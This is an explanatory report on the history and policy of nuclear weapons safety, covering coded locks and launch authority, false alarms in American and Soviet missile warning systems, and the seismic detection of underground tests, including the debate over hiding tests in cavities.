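American missile submarines went to sea for decades without PALs. They are hard to capture, no ally has custody of their missiles, and they are hard to reach by radio. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit a minute for extremely low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so sending it would take about 20 minutes. The Navy relied instead on several keys and on procedures that involved most of the crew, and it had added a use-control system by 1997. Britain's air-dropped bombs had no coded lock either, and crews armed them with a simple key until the last were retired in 1998.

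The PAL is often unlocked well before a weapon is used. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that on American land-based and submarine missiles, technicians unlock it before they fit the warhead to the missile. It therefore protects the warhead in storage and transit, while a separate system of codes and keys controls the launch. In an account from Air Force Global Strike Command, an officer who manages the codes for Minuteman III missiles compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. To launch the missile, crews still have to turn keys that each count as a "vote".

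### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a campaigner against nuclear weapons, wrote in 2004 that the code for unlocking these missiles had been 00000000 until 1977. He said that the Air Force had cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon flatly denied to Congress that this had been the code.

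Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition instructs crews to keep the eight dials on the launch centre's enabling panel at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for changing them before turning the switch that unlocks the missiles. The 1978 edition, for a new panel, tells crews to insert an unlock code. According to the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair also quotes, the change came about because the command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. It therefore planned to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and send it with the launch order.

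The Air Force's denial could still be true in a narrow sense. The 1973 manual describes the switch as releasing a "secure code", so the zeros may have been the resting position of the dials, with the real code stored elsewhere in the equipment. Even then, the crew could release the code without anything from outside. An outsider would have one chance in 100 million of guessing a random eight-digit code, but the code would not stop officers who could release it with a switch. Blair's main claim therefore holds, that before 1977 the crews did not need a secret code from higher command to launch. The rules and the need for other officers to take part held them back.

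The panel locked the Minuteman missile, not its warhead, so the dispute is not about permissive action links (PALs), although many accounts treat it that way. Kennedy's order, NSAM-160, covered only weapons assigned to NATO. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on PALs for Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready. Blair accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's order, which is fairer than saying it broke the order.

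### A valid order from a reckless president

No lock protects against a president who gives a valid order, because the order is what releases the codes. The card that the president carries proves who is speaking and does not contain the PAL codes. (Jimmy Carter's card once went to the cleaners.)

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to a 1948 policy. The defence secretary mainly advises, and a determined president could bypass him or her. There is no formal procedure for handling a lawful but foolish order, so stopping one depends on officers refusing to carry it out. Wellerstein doubts that they could easily recognise such an order, because bad judgement in a real crisis looks much less odd than a sudden attack in peacetime.

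In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to ignore White House orders unless he or Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Schlesinger later said he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) discusses both versions.

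Defenders of sole authority usually argue that an attack may leave only minutes to respond, and that an enemy might hope to paralyse a system that needs several people's consent. This is a reason to let one person order retaliation, but it is a weak reason to let one person order a first strike by the United States. Davis proposes that first use should need the assent of an independent authority, such as congressional leaders or the defence secretary. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, also wants limits on a president who would strike first without apparent cause. Engineers could enforce a requirement for a second official's assent by splitting a code between two officials, as was done with the old four-digit locks, but the government would first have to decide to give the second official a veto.

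Control may also weaken after a first authorised strike. Normally crews receive codes that work only for the missiles the president has chosen. Blair and colleagues warn that a president who fears losing contact might instead release a universal code, which unlocks everything. Two of the ten people who control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles would then be enough to launch. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for submarines.

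### Safer weapons in more dangerous places

One Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, liked PALs from the start. Agnew recalled that without them Stevenson had to keep his weapons under lock and key, but with them he could disperse his forces without worrying that somebody would use the bombs. Bellovin writes that the same advantage eventually won over the other generals, who could now place weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

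Kennedy's government made similar choices. According to the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials briefed the committee on 1 May, five weeks before NSAM-160, on Kennedy's decision to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces.

Dispersal can cancel out the benefit of a lock. If a PAL halves the chance that someone misuses a given weapon, but commanders respond by dispersing twice as many weapons to places where they could be misused, the total risk of misuse stays the same. Other risks go up, because more weapons are exposed to accidents on the road, and a commander about to lose them to an advancing army has a reason to ask for the codes early. On the other hand, dispersed weapons are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which reduces the pressure to use them first. In Europe the allies already had the weapons before the locks arrived, so the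 PALs probably reduced the risk there. The case for locks is weaker in a country that keeps its weapons in central storage and would move them out only because it had locks.

### Sharing locks with other nuclear powers

The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring what Bellovin's source calls "people watching people who watched still other people", with the military, the KGB and a political officer each having a part in control. China asked for the technology in the 1990s.

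Agnew wanted to go further and help India and Pakistan, which both tested weapons in 1998. He thought responding with sanctions alone was a mistake. He argued that a Pakistani leader might believe he had a bomb when in fact "some sergeant has it". In 2005 he put the idea to Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons programme. Brooks replied that the Energy Department's lawyers thought such help would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

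Agnew found this absurd because neither country had signed the treaty. But the United States had, and the treaty forbids it to help any state outside the five recognised powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons, whether or not that state has joined. A better objection is that a lock doesn't help anyone to make a bomb. The lawyers could reply that a lock makes a bomb easier to deploy, as General Stevenson had seen.

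Opponents of sharing can also argue that it rewards proliferation. If a country tests a weapon and then receives technical help as a responsible nuclear power, other countries may expect the same treatment. Supporters answer that refusing help won't make Pakistan disarm, while a stolen or misused Pakistani weapon would endanger people far beyond the country's borders.

Because an American PAL sits inside the weapon, engineers fitting one to a Pakistani warhead would need to know the warhead's arming circuits, which Pakistan has good reason to keep secret. Pakistan might also suspect that the device contained a hidden way to disable its arsenal. The United States, meanwhile, would be showing a foreign government how its locks resist tampering.

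General advice avoids most of these problems. American experts could explain why the lock should be deep inside the weapon, why it should limit wrong attempts and why the unit that holds the weapon shouldn't also hold the code. Agnew said the basic technology was unclassified, and much of this advice is already in print, so giving it would add little to what Pakistan could learn for itself. The advice could still make dispersing the warheads more attractive, so it would be most useful alongside an understanding that they stay in storage in peacetime.

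## Fixing false alarms in missile warning

Coded locks can't stop a valid launch order based on a false warning, and American and Russian warning systems have both produced false alarms that might have led to such an order. Engineers usually found and fixed the fault, but the next false alarm had a different cause.

### From sensor to president

After two false alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how a warning travelled from the sensors to the people who had to judge it.

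Satellites give the first sign of a missile launch by detecting infrared light from the exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* how American satellites distinguish this light from other bright spots. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the face of the Earth. The detectors pick up only wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and sea. The lower atmosphere also hides the missile for about the first minute, until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. A computer then compares each bright spot with the scans ten seconds before and after, because a missile moves much further in that time than a sunlit cloud.

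Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later by bouncing radio waves off them. Warning systems use both satellites and radars, an approach called dual phenomenology, because satellites react to heat and radars to solid objects, so a single natural event is unlikely to mislead both.

The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, a reserve post in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These three also received data directly from the satellites and from the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but they depended on NORAD for everything else.

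Officers at the four posts judged a warning in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, and crews began preparing aircraft to escape. The president would join the third stage, a missile attack conference. All this had to happen quickly, because a land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile could take much less.

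Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, or about seven a day. They also counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff kept the alarm from reaching that level.

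In two of the four cases, sensors had picked up real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that one missile's projected track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

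### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, days after the new radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, it detected the rising moon and set off NORAD's highest level of alarm. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* gives the moon echo's travel time as 2.6 seconds. By then Thule had sent out many more pulses, so the echo seemed to come from something much closer.

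Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impact points. But *Time* describes bombers poised on runways, and *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some versions mention a sense of panic. After the alarm, engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer.

Electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment near the antennas soon caused more false alarms, so crews fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at Thule and at a second radar in Alaska, until engineers installed a modification in July 1961.

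### Test data in the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, all four command posts received signs of a massive Soviet attack. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and neither showed any missiles.

According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Many accounts wrongly blame a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get one for lack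 of funds. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test centre outside the mountain.

One story from these months is hard to date. In a memoir by Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski plans to telephone President Carter, Odom reports that it is a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, to June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November, but the hour fits June better, because Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

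### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The number of missiles displayed kept changing and differed between command posts, and no sensor had detected anything.

To test its links to the other posts, NORAD constantly sent them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip in the equipment that assembled these messages caused the false alarm by turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD couldn't see what it was sending. Because the line check was a safeguard, the incident fits a theory that added safeguards can cause accidents.

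NORAD ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the error. On 6 June the error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Later attempts to make the suspect circuit fail did not work. Carter was surprised enough to put an exclamation mark beside the statement reporting this in his briefing.

### What was repaired by 1981 and unfinished in 1985

In 1981, GAO reported several fixes to NORAD's warning messages. New software traced each message through every stage to check that the output matched the input. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending, and NORAD's commander in chief had to release every outgoing warning. Ordinary communications tests replaced the earlier line checks.

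The military also changed its procedures. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would no longer put its forces on alert based on NORAD's display alone. It would wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data came directly from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater also wanted the warning system exempted from the normal rules for buying computers, which they compared to the rules for buying payroll machines. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It blamed the computer system's wider problems on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived.

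The wider problems remained in 1985. Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at the other three posts, so two posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences. Parts were becoming obsolete, and the software was hard to change. A power cut could still shut down the computers for five or six minutes, although a backup supply was due that November. False events were still occurring. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

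GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that, after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation. The Air Force expected to have spent more than $775 million by the end of that fiscal year and to need at least $535 million more. Engineers had fixed the known faults fairly quickly, but replacing the system that produced them was taking much longer.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

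Soviet satellites instead viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The long path through the atmosphere was also supposed to absorb reflected sunlight.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, this system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked its warnings, decided the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and according to Physics Today, the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

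Forden and colleagues worked out the probable cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana were in line, so high clouds could reflect far more sunlight towards the satellite than its designers had expected. The Soviets apparently dealt with this the next year by assigning a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields. Clouds that reflect sunlight towards one satellite won't reflect it towards the other. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

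Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to Petrov's superiors automatically, although he is often said to have kept it from them. They infer this because the General Staff seems to have called him for more information. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too early.

### A research rocket, 1995

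On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than their earlier ones. On Russian radar, its speed, its height and the parts it dropped matched those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. It was flying away from Russia, but a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere along its path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase that connected him to his military advisers.

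The Norwegians had sent out a notice in December that would have explained what the Russian radar crews saw, but the crews never received it. Accounts differ on why. Nuclear Museum, an American history site, says the notice never reached Russian officials, probably because of a bureaucratic error. The American military's European Command says Russia knew about the launch but nobody told the crews.

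Russian experts respond to Western alarm about the incident by saying that their system worked. Forden and colleagues partly agree. Russian satellites had the American missile fields in view, so Russia could confirm that no land-based missiles had taken off. But it had no reliable way to tell whether other Tridents were coming, which may explain why the alert lasted about ten minutes. By 2000 most of the satellites had failed, and the rest could monitor the missile fields for at most 17 hours a day.

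### What a second sensor is worth

A hypothetical example shows why dual phenomenology matters. Suppose a warning system produces three serious false alarms a year and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, the system would produce 3,000 false alarms and one real one, so any single alarm would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real.

A second sensor might detect 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms only three of the 3,000 false alarms. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real is then 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3), or about 25 per cent. But if a fault affecting both sensors makes the second confirm one false alarm in ten, it confirms 300 of them and the probability drops to about 0.3 per cent.

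| Over 1,000 years | False alarms that remain | Real attacks reported | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3,000 | 1 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Independent second sensor | 3 | 0.99 | about 25% |
| Second sensor with a shared fault | 300 | 0.99 | about 0.3% |

Engineers call a fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. In 1979 four command posts displayed the same false attack because all four displays depended on the same computer, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. The five launches reported to Petrov also shared a source, a single satellite looking towards the sun. The checks that worked, such as the raw satellite data in 1979, bypassed the faulty part. Combining satellite and radar data in one computer protects against a faulty sensor, but a fault in the computer can still cause a false alarm.

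Even with an independent second sensor, three out of four confirmed alarms in the example are false. The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack within the year is one in ten, an independently confirmed alarm is real about 97 per cent of the time. If the sensors share a fault, a confirmed alarm is real only 25 per cent of the time. Officers would have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in such a year, and a hidden shared fault would then be most dangerous.

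Real estimates need more detail. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster, and treats alarms as arriving at random times.

### Was June 1980 a near miss?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, arguing that people had caught the electronic errors. They also defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, saying that this protected the aircraft without sending any on a mission. A commentary on Warrior Maven, a military news site, relies on their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

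Bowsher told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. The Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s, according to Wright. At that rate, the chance of a test in any given half-hour is about one in 300, which is low for a single alarm but adds up over many.

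Budura's timeline supports parts of both views. Fourteen minutes after SAC's display first showed the missiles, the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD judged the information false almost at once. Ten minutes into the conference, the Pentagon nevertheless raised it to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer raised the conference level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but doing so set off further preparations for war. Three days later, SAC sounded the alarm for its crews again, although everyone knew by then that the equipment was producing false warnings.

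The United States was not close to launching missiles in June 1980. The president was not involved, the sensors showed no attack, and the missile counts made no sense. But the procedures kept raising readiness after the evidence showed that the alarm was false. Luckily, the false counts were random and therefore implausible. The attack simulated in November 1979 looked real, so the same delay in stopping the procedures would have been more dangerous then. The confusion also made Hart and Goldwater worry about whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data.

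Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and trusted the people who operated the system. To recognise a false alert, operators need time, as well as data from a source that the malfunction hasn't affected.

### Hotlines, launch notices and a shared warning centre

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They revised the agreement in 1971 and again in a 1976 protocol, which apparently stayed secret until 2013.

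A fast link doesn't make the two sides trust each other. After press reports of the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message through his ambassador saying that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans took almost three weeks to reply and called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. A more basic limit of a hotline is that a denial during an alarm is weak evidence, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it.

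Advance notice of a launch is more useful, because the other side can compare it with what its radars detect. Under a 1971 agreement, each superpower had to announce missile launches that would leave its territory in the direction of the other. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine missile. Neither agreement covered a Norwegian research rocket, and notice helps only if it reaches the radar crew.

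In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced plans to share warning data. American and Russian officers would sit in one room in Moscow, each with their own country's displays, and could see each other's. The two countries ran a temporary version over New Year 2000, in case computers failed at the change of date. They signed an agreement for a permanent centre in June 2000, but it never opened.

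Forden doubts that the centre would have helped much. American defence officials admitted that it would only have made it easier to pass on the notice of the Norwegian launch in 1995. Russia would never have trusted the United States to report its own surprise attack. Forden therefore thinks that help should make Russia more confident in its own sensors. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $200 million to launch seven satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground. Forden and colleagues suggested a cheaper measure, video cameras at each side's missile fields, though these could not cover submarines.

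A policy paper, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch: A Case for Unilateral Action*, argues instead that upgrades would probably increase the risk, by making a complicated system more complicated and its users more confident in it. The alarms of 1960 and 1983 both came from new equipment, which supports the point about complexity. Users' confidence matters only if leaders are prepared to launch in response to a warning. The paper therefore recommends helping Russia adapt its procedures to poorer warning, which would push it away from launch on warning.

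### More time to decide

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that the United States does not need launch on warning because it has submarines. The policy is meant to discourage a surprise attack on land-based missiles by ensuring that they are launched before the enemy's missiles can destroy them in their silos. But even if the United States lost all 450 of its land-based missiles, about 1,050 warheads at sea would survive, and having 1,500 instead would add little deterrence.

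Barack Obama promised as a candidate to take missiles off high alert, but his government's 2010 review kept them there. Officials argued that a president should have every option. They also feared that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, which could make the crisis worse. Wright answers that governments would not race if they removed launch on warning from their war plans, because they would then have no reason to return the missiles to high alert.

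Wright's argument is strong for the United States, but it is harder to apply to Russia, whose forces are more vulnerable to a first strike. Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that, because of this vulnerability, cutting each side's missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads would not reduce the danger. But launch on warning may not protect Russia either. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that Trident missiles fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radars detected them, and that missiles from the Pacific could arrive with no warning.

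China faced a similar choice in the 2010s, when its military was considering a warning system and a higher state of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) warned that false alarms are more common in a warning system's early years, and argued that an American decision to give up launch on warning could influence the debate in Beijing. The United States could take that step without a treaty. Taking missiles off alert gives a country extra time, which helps it avoid acting on its own false alarms even if no one can verify the change, though governments often assume that the step requires intrusive inspections.

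## Detecting underground nuclear tests

A government can take its own missiles off alert without checking on its rivals, but it is far less willing to give up nuclear testing unless it can tell whether they have stopped too, because designers rely on tests to develop new warheads. Tests in the air spread radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. A test deep underground may release none, leaving ground shaking as the main evidence. From 1958 onwards, negotiators argued over whether seismologists could interpret this evidence well enough to verify compliance with a ban.

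### What seismologists have to work out

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US technical review, divides test monitoring into steps. Detection means noticing that something happened, location means finding where, and identification means telling an explosion from an earthquake. Characterisation means estimating the yield and determining whether the explosion was nuclear.

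Software detects an event by comparing the strength of the ground's movement over a short period with its average over a longer one, and reports a signal when the ratio exceeds a threshold. A group of seismometers can detect weaker signals than a single one because adding their records together cancels part of the noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives the theoretical gain in sensitivity as the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 would be four times as sensitive as one.

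Analysts must then decide which signals at different stations came from the same event. In September 1957 the United States exploded RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton device in Nevada, in the first underground test to contain all its radioactive products. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the Atomic Energy Commission announced a maximum detection distance of "only 250 miles". After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument recorded many wiggles of about that size that day. Worldwide, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as RAINIER's.

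Seismologists locate seismic events mostly from P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through rock much as sound travels through air. If they know how fast the waves moved, they can use the arrival times at several stations to work out where the waves started. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called GNOME about 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. The initial analysis put the explosion some 130 kilometres deep, where only an earthquake could have happened, because wave speeds in the crust turned out to vary from region to region. Corrections for each region solve this problem, but seismologists need events whose true position is known to work them out.

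Identifying whether a signal came from an explosion or an earthquake was the hardest step. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should move up first. An earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, which pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. In 1958 the direction of this "first motion" was the only accepted way to tell the two apart. It proved very unreliable, because background noise often hides the start of the wave.

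A better method compares body waves with surface waves. Body waves, which include P-waves, pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along its surface. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. In data from Nevada, earthquakes made surface waves more than six times larger, on average, than explosions with body waves of the same size. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later studied events of magnitude 4.5 and above. They could identify 90 per cent of them as earthquakes from their depth or a position well out to sea, and classified the rest by comparing the waves. But seismologists developed the method in the early and mid-1960s, too late to help the first test-ban negotiators.

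### The experts of 1958

When the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July 1958, the only data on underground nuclear tests came from a single test, RAINIER. Two young physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown (later President Carter's defence secretary), drew up the American plan for 650 control posts. They wanted to see a clear first motion at five stations for 90 per cent of all events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed about 100 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, and thought existing earthquake stations could detect underground ones. Western experts objected that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires in a seismometer.

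The conference adopted a compromise network proposed by Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation. Most of its posts would have about ten seismometers, and Penney expected the network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The remaining 10 per cent would need on-site inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The conference didn't settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

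The two sides also disagreed about what the meeting was for. Eisenhower had described such studies as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet Union took this to mean that a treaty would follow and sent a senior diplomat with its scientists. The United States meant that the experts should find out whether a treaty was feasible, and sent physicists and seismologists with three fairly junior observers from the State Department.

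### Romney's earthquakes

In October 1958 the United States held another series of underground tests in Nevada, and in January its chief negotiator told the Soviets that the results were discouraging. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then gave Congress a new estimate that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

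Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several estimates that all erred in the same direction. Romney assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when there are about 7,500. He thought Penney's network would reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but even a sparser network can reach 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated the signals that explosions produce in most hard rock. His formula gave a five-kiloton test a magnitude of 4.4. At the main Soviet test site it would register almost 5, and earthquakes of that size are about a quarter as common as those of magnitude 4.4.

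Romney had little data. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the Nevada series gave useful seismic data, and American estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes were extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936. When seismologists used better records in 1962, they lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

The Soviets first refused to discuss the Nevada data because the seismometers weren't the model specified at Geneva, which was a weak objection. Their stronger objection was that the Americans had included stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions when they averaged readings to calculate magnitudes. A layer in the upper mantle bends waves away from this "shadow zone", so signals there are faint. Including them made the explosions look smaller and the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for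 them look larger.

### One magnitude, three yields

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above the lowest level it thought it could police, which it put at magnitude 4.75. Negotiators cared about yield, however, and seismometers don't measure yield. Seismologists estimate it from a formula of the form m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the test site. To find the yield, they subtract a from the magnitude, divide by b and raise ten to the power of the result. Richards and Zavales give three versions:

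| Formula | Where it comes from | Calculation for m = 4.75 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | What Romney apparently used around 1959 | 0.85 ÷ 0.667 = 1.28 | about 19 kt |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, published in 1981 | 0.83 ÷ 0.81 = 1.02 | about 10 kt |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | about 2.5 kt |

The same seismic signal can come from a 10-kiloton explosion in Nevada or one a quarter that size in Kazakhstan. Part of the difference comes from the material around the device. An explosion in loose alluvium produces about a seventh as much signal as one in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, and about a fourteenth as much as one in granite. The rest comes from the path the waves take to the seismic station, since some regions of the Earth weaken them more than others.

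A limit of magnitude 4.75 would have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States, because explosions of the same size produced stronger seismic signals there, although neither side knew it. In March 1960 Moscow accepted the figure but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and no quota of inspections. An early hint of the regional difference came that same month, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported a signal as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would give under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, said he didn't believe the report, but today's formulas suggest it was about right.

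### Hiding a test in a cavity

By then, Latter had given the test ban's opponents a new argument. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits in close contact with rock. The explosion crushes and melts the rock, and much of the shock travels outwards. If the device hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back without permanent damage, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated in 1959 that this effect, called decoupling, could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a large test would resemble a small one.

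When Latter and Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva, Bethe thought the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". Presenting it implied that the Americans expected the Soviets to cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists accepted the physics but denied that anyone had shown the method would work in practice.

A panel under Lloyd Berkner, set up by Eisenhower's science adviser, estimated that the seismic signal would likely be reduced by a factor of about ten, depending on the rock. American chemical explosions in 1960 supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), citing the National Research Council, reports that the largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The Council expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock.

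Digging the cavity is difficult even for a country with no need to hide it. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, expecting it to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity. Kitov estimates that concealing a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. To dig a sphere of that size, a country would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock without being detected by satellite. Gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock and reach detectors. These obstacles don't rule out decoupling for small tests, but they make Latter's worst case seem unlikely.

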